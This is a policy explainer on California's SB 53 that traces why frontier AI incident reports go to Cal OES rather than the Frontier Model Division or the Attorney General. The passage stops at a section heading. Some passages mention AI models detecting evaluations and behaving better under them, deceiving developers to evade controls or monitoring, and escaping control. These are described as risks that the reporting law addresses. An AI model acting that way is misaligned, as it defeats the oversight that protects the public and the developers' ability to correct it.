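# Why California's SB 53 sends frontier AI incident reports to Cal OES

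## The regulator that SB 1047 would have created

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES, an existing office that coordinates the state's response to disasters, does not license AI models or set safety standards for them.

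The law concerns "frontier models", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Incident reporting means that a developer tells a public authority when something has gone wrong with such a model, for example if someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output). What the authority does next depends a good deal on which authority it is. It might respond to the danger, investigate a possible breach of the law, or collect many reports and learn from them.

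Four state bodies were involved, and none had an established role in supervising AI developers. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is an umbrella agency for the state's own administration. It includes the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, sues on its behalf and runs a whistleblower hotline. Cal OES handles disasters and houses the state's cybersecurity centre.

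Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a new office for frontier AI in his 2024 bill, SB 1047. That office, rather than Cal OES, would have received the incident reports.

### The Frontier Model Division

Senator Scott Wiener wanted a dedicated overseer before SB 1047. In September 2023 he announced SB 294, an "intent bill", which is an outline published to gather comments. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, explained that AI companies would disclose how they tested their models for danger, and "a reviewing body" would assess the disclosures and carry out audits. The announcement did not name the body or propose incident reports.

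Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. Before training a model above the 10^26 threshold, or one of similar ability, a developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as significant help in making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could rule this out would have certified that to the Division under penalty of perjury. Any other developer would have had to write a safety protocol, give the Division a copy, build in the means to shut the model down and certify its compliance every year.

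The Division would have had wide powers, but developers would not need its approval to train or release a model. It could not sue developers itself, but would advise the Attorney General, who would go to court, on possible violations. The Division would also issue guidance and standards, and developers that could not rule out a hazardous capability would have to implement that guidance. In practice this came close to a power to make rules. The Division would also accredit outside certifiers, publish summaries of what developers had certified, run confidential forums for companies to compare how they managed risk, and publish the incident reports it received with the names removed.

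The bill would have let the Division charge developers fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, from which the Division could spend only what the Legislature appropriated.

The Division would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim one. Wiener's bill therefore already connected AI incidents with emergency powers. But it gave Cal OES no role, and it would be a stretch to say that this clause anticipated the choice of Cal OES in 2025.

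The Department of Technology was a slightly odd place for such an office. In its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed the duties of the department's director as advising the Governor on the state's information technology, setting standards for it, and reducing duplication and cost. These duties concern the state's own systems, not private companies' products. The amended bill that the committee examined still kept the Division in the department.

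After the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments for a hearing on 18 June. They would move the Division from the Department of Technology directly into GovOps and put a new Board of Frontier Models above it. The Board would have five members. The Governor would appoint one each from the open-source community, industry and academia, and each house of the Legislature would appoint one. The amendments would also let the Division accredit the auditors whom developers would have to hire and adjust the computing thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. With both powers, the Division would determine who fell under the law and how strictly it applied to them, and the committee wanted the Board to bring more transparency, accountability and public participation to those decisions. The committee gave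 no separate reason for the move to GovOps.

The Board therefore dates from June 2024, and the bill contained both the Board and the Division for about two months, until the Division's removal in August. The text of 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the Division under the Board's "direct supervision" and made the Board independent of the Department of Technology. In this version, the Division no longer accredited auditors and instead issued guidance on audits. It kept its fees, its emergency duties and its task of publishing anonymised incident reports.

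### Why the Division disappeared

Anthropic (2024), a frontier model developer that the Division would have overseen, made the fullest argument against it. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, the company said it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It objected that the bill allowed the state to penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The state would need someone to define adequate precautions, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to do so, because best practice in AI safety was still a research question. It argued that the Division would have a broad, vague mandate and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models, and that it might, depending on its opinions or politics, harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies.

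Anthropic proposed holding developers liable for actual catastrophes and mostly letting them decide what their safety protocols contained. This would have left the Division with little to do, and the company asked the Legislature to eliminate it. Other critics shared the worry about the Division's competence. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reported that many doubted it would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

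The bill's supporters had answers to some of these objections. The Assembly committee said that SB 1047 "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime" and noted that it covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Division could not have lowered that figure, and it would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards when changing the computing thresholds. The Board's mixed membership was meant to guard against bias.

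These replies address the fear of an office out of control better than the doubt about expertise. A new division could hire specialists, but nobody could show in advance that it would attract good ones when AI companies wanted the same people. The doubt also applied to the alternatives. Anthropic proposed that GovOps take over the power to raise the thresholds, but GovOps had no evident experience building frontier models either.

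Wiener removed the Division from the bill in the amendments of 15 August. Nathan Calvin described the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that it responded to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Wiener added in his press release that enforcement had always run through the Attorney General's office, so the simplification took little away from the bill. According to Calvin, the Division's three most important responsibilities passed to GovOps: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

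The amended bill kept the Board and expanded it from five members to nine. The new seats were for experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. GovOps would have written the regulations and guidance, but none could have taken effect without the Board's approval.

Anthropic had succeeded in having the Division removed from the bill, but some of its powers remained. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. It was still uneasy about GovOps, which could bind auditors, whereas the Division would only have advised them. The company feared that poor audit rules might bring back some of the prescriptive enforcement that the amendments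 had otherwise narrowed.

### Where the incident reports would have gone

The deadline for reporting an incident stayed the same from the first version of SB 1047 to the last, but the recipient of the reports and the definition of an incident changed.

| Text of SB 1047 | Recipient of reports | Deadline | What counted as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, 7 February 2024 | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | 72 hours | Any of four kinds of event |
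| As amended, 3 July 2024 | Frontier Model Division, in GovOps, under the Board | 72 hours | The four kinds, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm |
| Final text, passed 28–29 August 2024 | Attorney General | 72 hours | The four kinds, with the same condition |

The four kinds of incident were, broadly, a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request; the theft, leak, misuse or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them; a critical failure of the controls around a model; and unauthorised use of a model for dangerous ends. In the February text, the model's own conduct counted only if it was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The later texts dropped those words, so a single act could qualify, but added the condition about critical harm to all four kinds.

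That condition was hard to meet. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model's largely unsupervised criminal conduct; or harm of comparable gravity. If an employee opened a file of model weights without permission but did nothing with it, the February text required the developer to report the incident, while the July text required a report only if the incident demonstrably made critical harm more likely. Neither version required anyone to have been harmed, so a near miss could qualify.

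The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. In July, Anthropic asked for 15 days, the period SB 53 later adopted. Citing its own experience deploying models, it argued that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help them. The August amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, and Anthropic complained about it again in its letter to Newsom.

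The amendments did change who would receive incident reports. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to report each incident to the Attorney General. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* noted at the time that both compliance statements and incident notices would now go to that office. Neither would go to GovOps or the Board, so the new regulator had lost the job of receiving incident reports before the bill reached Newsom.

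Calvin does not explain this in his overview of the amendments. He did not rank incident reporting among the three most important responsibilities, and he does not mention where the reports would now go. The most likely explanation, inferred from the structure of the text, is that developers had been due to file several kinds of document with the Division, and those documents needed another recipient when Wiener removed it. The Attorney General already enforced the bill and received whistleblower disclosures under it.

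The change also affected what the reports were for. The Division would have had to publish them in anonymised form so that other developers and the public could learn from them, and a separate committee would have advised the Governor on emergencies. The final bill dropped both the duty to publish and the emergency provisions, and it did not tell the Attorney General to analyse the reports or pass them on to anyone. The Attorney General could have sued, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer would therefore have been reporting its own failures to the office most likely to sue it. That would have given it some reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly and let its lawyers write the report, although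 the risk of being sued was also a reason to report.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it a day later by 29 votes to 9. Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for choosing which models to regulate by their size and for lacking empirical grounding. The objection about size had some force, and the bill's supporters had partly conceded it. In June the Assembly committee had acknowledged that models above the 10^26 threshold might turn out to be harmless, and that a model trained with a tenth of that computing power might one day be able to cause a critical harm, so it wanted someone to be able to move the threshold. This would have only partly solved the problem,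 because the regulator could not have changed the $100 million minimum, and the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

Neither criticism concerns the choice of agency. A bill with better thresholds and more evidence behind them could have sent its incident reports to a new division, to the Attorney General or to Cal OES. The veto ended the proposed Board of Frontier Models, but it was not a rejection of the Frontier Model Division or of the idea that a specialised AI office should receive incident reports, because neither was still in the bill. Wiener had removed the division six weeks earlier. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to work out another approach.

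## The working group's case for adverse-event reporting

Newsom chose three people to lead the Working Group: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 he asked them to help the state find an effective approach to using and governing generative AI, including guardrails against its material risks. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report offered principles that officials could use in writing laws, but took no position on any bill.

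The group had published a draft for comment in March and received more than 60 submissions, mostly from academia, industry and civil society. Several people complained that the draft did not define terms such as "incident" and "harm". Some warned that a statewide database would be hard to run and would cost companies money, and others wanted the state to work with existing reporting schemes. Several also doubted that California's government knew enough about AI to regulate it, as critics of SB 1047 had doubted the Frontier Model Division's expertise.

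In the final version, the working group put more weight on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, so that the volume of reports would not hide the important ones. It also added a warning about "reporting fatigue" and noted the immunity that aviation offers to people who report. It did not define an AI incident.

### What testing before release misses

Adverse-event reporting means collecting reports of harm or malfunction once a product is in use. The Working Group's case for it starts with the limits of developers' pre-release testing methods, which Bommasani and colleagues call "nascent and ad hoc". A model's score on an exam written for humans may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a job. Models also tend to do worse in unfamiliar settings, and customers can use a general-purpose model in almost any setting. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a knife, whose safety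 in general is a different question from its safety on a playground.

There is also evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better under evaluation, the test will understate the harm it could do later, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. The writers considered these effects to have been benign so far.

Companies were disclosing little about their models' effects after release. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped compile, scored major developers on what they revealed about their models. They averaged 15 percent in this area, lower than in any other.

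The Working Group presented its case for reporting as a response to the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late. The group therefore recommended measures that produce evidence, such as incident reports, published disclosures and access for outside researchers. This suited Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 partly for its lack of empirical grounding.

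The argument for adverse-event reporting is strongest for failures that happen often on a small scale before they happen on a large one. It is weaker for a catastrophe with no smaller incidents before it, because the first report would arrive after the damage. For such cases, the working group wanted policymakers to use modelling and simulation. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm.

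### Benefits and costs

Bommasani and colleagues claim that incident reporting has four benefits. They build on a 2023 recommendation from the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Some of them also wrote that recommendation, so it is not independent support.

- **Unexpected harms.** A regulator can define an incident by its result, such as material harm to life, property or finances, without listing every way in which AI might cause it.
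- **Prevention.** A company that sees a serious problem in the reports may fix it voluntarily, and pooled reports can reveal a weakness that several systems share. Shared weaknesses are common in AI: a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, often works on other models too.
- **Coordination.** If everyone reports in the same format, government and industry can spot patterns and respond to them together.
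- **Low cost.** A company has to report only when something goes wrong, and the agency can wait for reports instead of inspecting companies continuously. The state could also add the system to existing oversight and so have less need for a new institution.

The difficulties that the writers concede cast some doubt on the claim that reporting would cost little. Someone has to read the reports and investigate them. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expects its mandatory reporting scheme for cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the writers think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. A Californian system would presumably be much cheaper, since it would cover a handful of frontier developers rather than critical infrastructure across the country. But it might struggle to hire specialists, as the Frontier Model Division would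 have.

Underreporting is the harder problem. People often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and companies can't report incidents they aren't equipped to notice. The working group expects reporting to work better when companies and regulators both want to address a risk, or when the law protects people who report. A developer whose model weights have been stolen may want the state's help, but one that discovers its own model deceiving its staff may see less to gain from telling anyone.

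### What other industries taught

The Working Group drew on several existing systems.

| System | How it works | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration | Confidentiality and limited immunity encourage people to report |
| Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System | Two federal health agencies collect and analyse reports of possible side effects | Many events go unreported, even when reporting is mandatory |
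| CISA's cyber incident reporting | One web portal takes both mandatory and voluntary reports | The two kinds of report can work together, but reviewing them costs money |
| California's data breach law | Companies must give notice when personal data is exposed, and the Legislature has widened the law several times | A definition can start narrow and grow as new threats appear |
| AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | Software scans the news for AI incidents around the world | A system can reach a wide audience, but separate schemes should be combined so that people do not tire of reporting |

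Aviation is the most instructive case for AI developers, who may also have to admit their own mistakes. Reports go to NASA, which is not the aviation regulator, so people can admit mistakes to an agency that does not punish them. Bommasani and colleagues mention this arrangement but do not draw that lesson. The final text of SB 1047 would have sent reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

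The comparison with aviation has limits because there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of the model or the accident might be enough to identify the company. Aviation has so many pilots and flights that it is fairly easy to hide who filed a report.

### The proposed design

The group recommended a hybrid system, in which developers must report certain incidents and users of their models may report them. The state would require reports where it most needs information and rely on incentives elsewhere. Developers can examine the model and their own records, while users see what happens when the model is in use. But voluntary reports are less predictable, and the agency needs staff to identify the reliable ones. California has since adopted this combination. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, both frontier developers and members of the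 public can submit reports through its portal.

Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with "a tightly defined set of harms". Reporting systems in other fields had sometimes required too much and received more reports than they could use. Under the proposal, the agency would regularly review the reports, look for new kinds of risk and revise the definition. They also suggested that lawmakers consider letting the agency itself widen the definition.

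This advice is in tension with the promise that reporting will catch unexpected harms. One way to reconcile them is to require a report of any AI failure that causes more than a certain amount of damage, whatever the cause. Such a rule is narrow, but it does not require anyone to predict the failure. It would still exclude near misses, which the working group lists among the useful things that reporting systems collect in other fields. Information about near misses would have to come from voluntary reports.

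The writers also suggest, less convincingly, that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results. This might encourage better testing. But they themselves argue that testing cannot show everything that happens in use, so a good test record is a poor reason to stop requiring reports.

The working group recommended sharing reports with agencies that have authority and expertise in the relevant field. Those agencies could often act under their existing powers, without any law specific to AI. The reports could stay confidential to protect companies' secrets, but the agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

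Suppose a water company uses a frontier model to control its pumps. The developer tested the model carefully, but never with this company's old control software. The model misreads a pressure signal, overrides a limit and bursts a water main. Nobody gets hurt, but the repairs cost $3 million.

1. The water company sends in a voluntary report. It can describe the damage but does not know why the model overrode the limit.
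2. The developer hears from its customer, checks its records and finds that the model made the same mistake at two other utilities without breaking anything. If the definition covers serious property damage, the developer must report the burst main. It may not have to report the two near misses.
3. The receiving agency compares the two reports and sees that the fault could affect other water systems. It alerts the state's drinking-water regulator, which can act under its existing powers, and sends an anonymised warning to other developers.
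4. At its next review, the agency considers whether the definition should include near misses at utilities.

If the definition covered only deaths and injuries, the state would learn of the accident only if the water company or the developer chose to report it. Under any definition, much depends on whether staff at the agency that receives the reports can recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same fault, and whether they know whom to call.

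### The argument over whether SB 53 followed the advice

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both cited the Working Group. Their letters appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, wrote that SB 53 "takes exactly this approach" to incident reporting by requiring developers to report a tightly defined set of incidents and letting members of the public report them too.

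The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations argued that the bill departed from the Working Group's findings. Other companies often modify a developer's model or build products on it. The coalition said the Working Group had recognised this whole chain of companies but the bill had not done so sufficiently. It argued that the original developer could not be expected to report incidents in systems it did not control. It also objected to the 15-day deadline because a developer might not know all the facts by then.

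The sponsors were right about the bill's basic design, which closely matches the Working Group's recommendation. The coalition had a fair point about control, since Bommasani and colleagues say that developers may not know how others use their models, especially when anyone can download them. But the July text started the 15-day reporting period only when the developer discovered an incident, so it did not punish a company for failing to report an incident it didn't know about. The Working Group did not recommend a deadline, so neither side could cite the group in support of its position on that question.

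### No agency named

The Working Group did not propose Cal OES, the Attorney General, a new AI office or any other specific agency to receive the reports. Bommasani and colleagues refer only to "regulators" and "agencies" in general. They say a reporting system needs enough staff and money to review reports, a simple form, requirements that are easy to change and a readiness to use existing powers early. Their work supports incident reporting but doesn't explain why SB 53 sends the reports to Cal OES.

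The Working Group's preference for existing structures counts somewhat against reviving the Frontier Model Division, but it does not settle which existing agency should receive the reports. The group's frequent references to CISA, a cybersecurity agency, could support choosing Cal OES, which houses the state's cybersecurity centre. But the group also wanted reports to reach agencies with regulatory authority in the relevant field, and Cal OES does not regulate AI developers. Neither point shows which agency the group would have chosen.

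In the findings of the September 2025 bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers said they wanted public authorities to learn of risks promptly so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond". The Working Group also wanted quick communication, but it was more interested in what the state could learn from many reports over time.

The recommendation did little to constrain the choice of agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the same passage, on combining mandatory and voluntary reports, in two analyses of SB 53. In July the committee used it to support a system run by the Attorney General, and in its analysis for 11 September it used it to support one run by Cal OES.

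## How the reports moved from the Attorney General to Cal OES

The early version of SB 53 contained only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, as Wiener explained in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. These were protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and CalCompute, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 and waited for the Working Group's report before deciding what else to add. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, still without a reporting requirement.

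Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53 on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. The July text gave nearly all the state's work to the Attorney General, who would set up the reporting system, review every report from a developer and sue for penalties. From 2027 the Attorney General could also change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, and so decide which companies the law covered.

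In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, but it did not propose Cal OES instead. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring developers to warn the appropriate law enforcement agency of such a threat within 24 hours and send the Attorney General a full report later. Other amendments from the same hearing gave the Attorney General more duties, including publishing a yearly anonymised summary of the reports and, from 2030, receiving summaries of independent audits.

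### The amendments of 5 September

The bill moved the reporting system from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) on 5 September 2025. The change appears in two floor analyses, which Assembly staff write to brief members before a vote. The Attorney General runs the system in the analysis of the 2 September text, *SB 53* (2025), and Cal OES runs it in the analysis of the 5 September text, *SB 53* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a dated history of the bill, lists no amendments between those two days. The people negotiating the bill may have agreed on the change earlier.

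The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer." Instead, the Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the definition, which only the Legislature can turn into law. The July text would also have made large developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. The amended text had them send summaries of these assessments to Cal OES confidentially instead.

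| Task | Text of 8 July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025, which became law |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and review incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Receive assessments of risk from internal use | No agency, because developers would publish them | Cal OES, as confidential summaries |
| Keep the definition of covered developers up to date | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology, by advice to the Legislature |
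| Sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Receive whistleblower reports | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Plan CalCompute | GovOps | GovOps |

The definition of a critical safety incident also narrowed between July and September. In July, any unauthorised access to a model's weights counted, but by 5 September it counted only if it caused death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model no longer counted if it damaged only property, and a model's deception of its developer counted only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES would therefore probably receive fewer reports than the Attorney General would have under the July text.

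The Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee on Monday 8 September because the floor amendments were substantial. The committee approved it on Thursday, the Assembly passed it on Friday by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes on Saturday by 29 votes to 8.

The bill changed faster than the official analyses were updated. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), dated 12 September, correctly names Cal OES in its summary of the bill, but reproduces a statement from Wiener's office and a letter from supporters in which developers report to the Attorney General. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 5 September text contains the same outdated passages and twice calls Cal OES the "Office of Emergency Management".

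These passages have no legal effect and are probably left over from earlier drafts. Wiener's statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for 11 September already named the Office of Emergency Services. But the errors suggest that the choice of agency received little scrutiny in the bill's last week.

### What Wiener and Newsom said

At the committee's hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked intensively on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He told members that the Attorney General would lose the power to issue regulations and that companies would send their internal risk assessments confidentially to Cal OES. He did not mention that the incident reports had also moved to Cal OES, and no member asked about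 the choice of agency.

Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also testified that the amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. Newsom's staff therefore helped negotiate the amendments that brought in Cal OES, but neither Billen nor Wiener said who had proposed that change.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues on the podcast in October that finding an agency to administer a law is one of the most annoying parts of legislating. He said stakeholders fight over the choice because they like some agencies and dislike others, and agencies often don't want the work, even when they are an obvious fit. "So, we went with OES in the end," he said, calling it a great department and adding that "it was a process getting there".

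Wiener's stated explanation is very general. He did not say which stakeholders had objected to which agency, or whether the Attorney General, the Department of Technology or Cal OES had tried to avoid the job. He praised Cal OES without giving a reason for preferring it.

Newsom did not explain the change either. In his signing message, he wrote that SB 53 would help the state "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents" and act quickly to protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This is close to what Cal OES does, but he did not name the office. Cal OES's *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025) reprints the message beside a summary of the office's new duties but doesn't explain why the office received them.

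Any more specific reason has to be inferred from what the agencies already did, what the work would cost and when the text changed.

### Inferred reasons: what Cal OES already did

The most obvious possible reason for the move is that Cal OES includes the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates state government's cybersecurity work and the sharing of information about threats. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses included the centre in its summary of existing law relevant to SB 53. In the same session, lawmakers passed AB 979, which required the centre to write a guide to sharing information between the cybersecurity and AI communities. The centre already handled confidential warnings about computer systems, so it could reasonably take in reports about AI models.

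This explanation has two problems. The centre was already part of Cal OES in July, when Wiener chose the Attorney General, so its existence can't explain why he changed his mind. And the September definition excluded most of the incidents that a cybersecurity centre would know how to handle. If hackers copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The centre would have less obvious expertise in a model that deceives its developer or helps someone make a biological weapon.

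In August 2026 Newsom called for an AI Cyber Defense Program inside the centre, according to Escalon Times' *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*. This shows that he now sees the centre as a place for AI work, but it doesn't settle why the reports moved to Cal OES, because SB 53 may be part of the reason he sees it that way.

Cal OES had also studied the dangers of AI before SB 53. Under an executive order Newsom issued in September 2023, the state examined AI threats to its critical infrastructure. On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 896, which required Cal OES to keep analysing such threats, including any that could cause mass casualties. The California Governor's Office (2024) announced the same day that Cal OES was already working with frontier model companies to analyse energy infrastructure.

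This work seems a better fit than the cybersecurity centre alone, because it gave Cal OES some contact with the companies that would have to report and some experience with catastrophic risks. Legislative staff knew about it, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833*, an analysis of a bill on AI in critical infrastructure, lists it next to the centre. But Cal OES had been studying how AI might damage power grids and water systems, which is different from judging whether a developer has lost control of a model. Like the centre, the work was also well under way when Wiener first chose the Attorney General.

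The law's design suggests that lawmakers did not choose Cal OES because it could act fast. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents to Cal OES, while warnings of imminent danger go within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the incident. Lawmakers were therefore not relying on the reports to Cal OES to set off an emergency response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that law enforcement agencies were "better equipped to respond swiftly and effectively", in ways that Cal OES might not be. This is weaker evidence, because the committee had used the same sentence about the Attorney General in July and changed only the name, so it probably did not assess how fast Cal OES could respond.

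### Inferred reasons: cost and control

The Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads, had expected the work to require eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, and to cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. It said it could not absorb these costs and would need extra money from the Legislature. This is the closest the record comes to showing the reluctance that Wiener described.

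The estimate is a documented fact, but nobody has said that it caused the switch, and several things count against that:

- The figures covered investigations and lawsuits as well as reports. The Attorney General kept the lawsuits, so moving the reports would have saved only part of the money. The department did not say how much.
- The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines the cost of bills, amended SB 53 after its vote on 29 August. The text that resulted, on 2 September, still named the Attorney General.
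- GovOps estimated that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million, and it kept that task.
- Cal OES would need staff to read the reports too. The Senate's analysis of 12 September still gave the Justice Department's figures and had none for Cal OES.

Cal OES also had a limited budget for new duties. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1200, which would have required the office to run more disaster exercises, partly because it would have cost millions of dollars a year. The Justice Department's request may have made the Attorney General a less attractive choice to receive the reports, but it does not show that Cal OES was cheaper.

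The Governor may also have influenced the change, perhaps because he wanted to learn of AI incidents through his own administration. Cal OES is part of his office, while voters elect the Attorney General separately. On 5 September, just after negotiations with Newsom's staff, the tasks of receiving incident reports and redefining who the law covered both moved from the Attorney General to bodies under the Governor.

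But the new definition process could have been a concession to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Attorney General's loss of regulatory power among the changes made to satisfy them. And a wish for control would not by itself explain the choice of Cal OES, because the Department of Technology and GovOps also answer to the Governor.

Cal OES had a stronger connection to national security than either of them. Newsom wrote in his signing message that oversight of AI safety involves joint work with the federal government, particularly on national security. By August 2026, the director of Cal OES was also the state's homeland security advisor (California Governor's Office, 2026). This connection might explain why a Governor who wanted the reports inside his administration would choose Cal OES, but this is a guess about what his staff argued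 for.

Lawmakers may also have wanted to avoid creating a new agency. This would help explain why Wiener did not revive the Frontier Model Division or the Board of Frontier Models. It does not explain the September switch to Cal OES, because the Attorney General's office already existed too.

### Inferred reasons: separating reports from enforcement

The July text of SB 53, like the final version of SB 1047, would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who could sue over them. The final law sends them to Cal OES, which cannot sue, much as aviation safety reports go to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. Perhaps the best argument for the change is that companies may report more candidly to an agency that cannot sue them, whether or not anyone made that argument at the time.

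The law only partly separates incident reporting from enforcement. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and the committee's summary of the bill mentions no immunity for companies that report. The Attorney General can still seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident. Whistleblowers' reports also still go to the Attorney General, so the drafters were not trying to keep all sensitive information away from that office.

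There is little sign that companies asked for the change of recipient. The committee's long list of concessions to opponents does not include it. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, wrote in its letter only that developers would report incidents "to the state".

The confidential summaries of internal risk may have mattered more. Once companies no longer had to publish these assessments, the state needed somewhere secure to receive them, and sending the incident reports to the same place would have been convenient. Wiener presented the confidential filing as a protection for companies, but he did not say it was why he chose Cal OES. The Attorney General could probably have kept the summaries secret too, since existing law already requires that office to keep information from its whistleblower hotline confidential while it reviews a call.

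In a joint letter on the amended bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to take "serious steps" to protect the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. Without such protection, they argued, collecting the information could make Californians less safe.

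## How reporting to Cal OES works and what 2026 showed

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting rules fill one section of the state's Business and Professions Code, 22757.13, and cover only "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
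2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

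The first three kinds all require actual harm. Only the fourth can be a near miss.

### What a developer has to file

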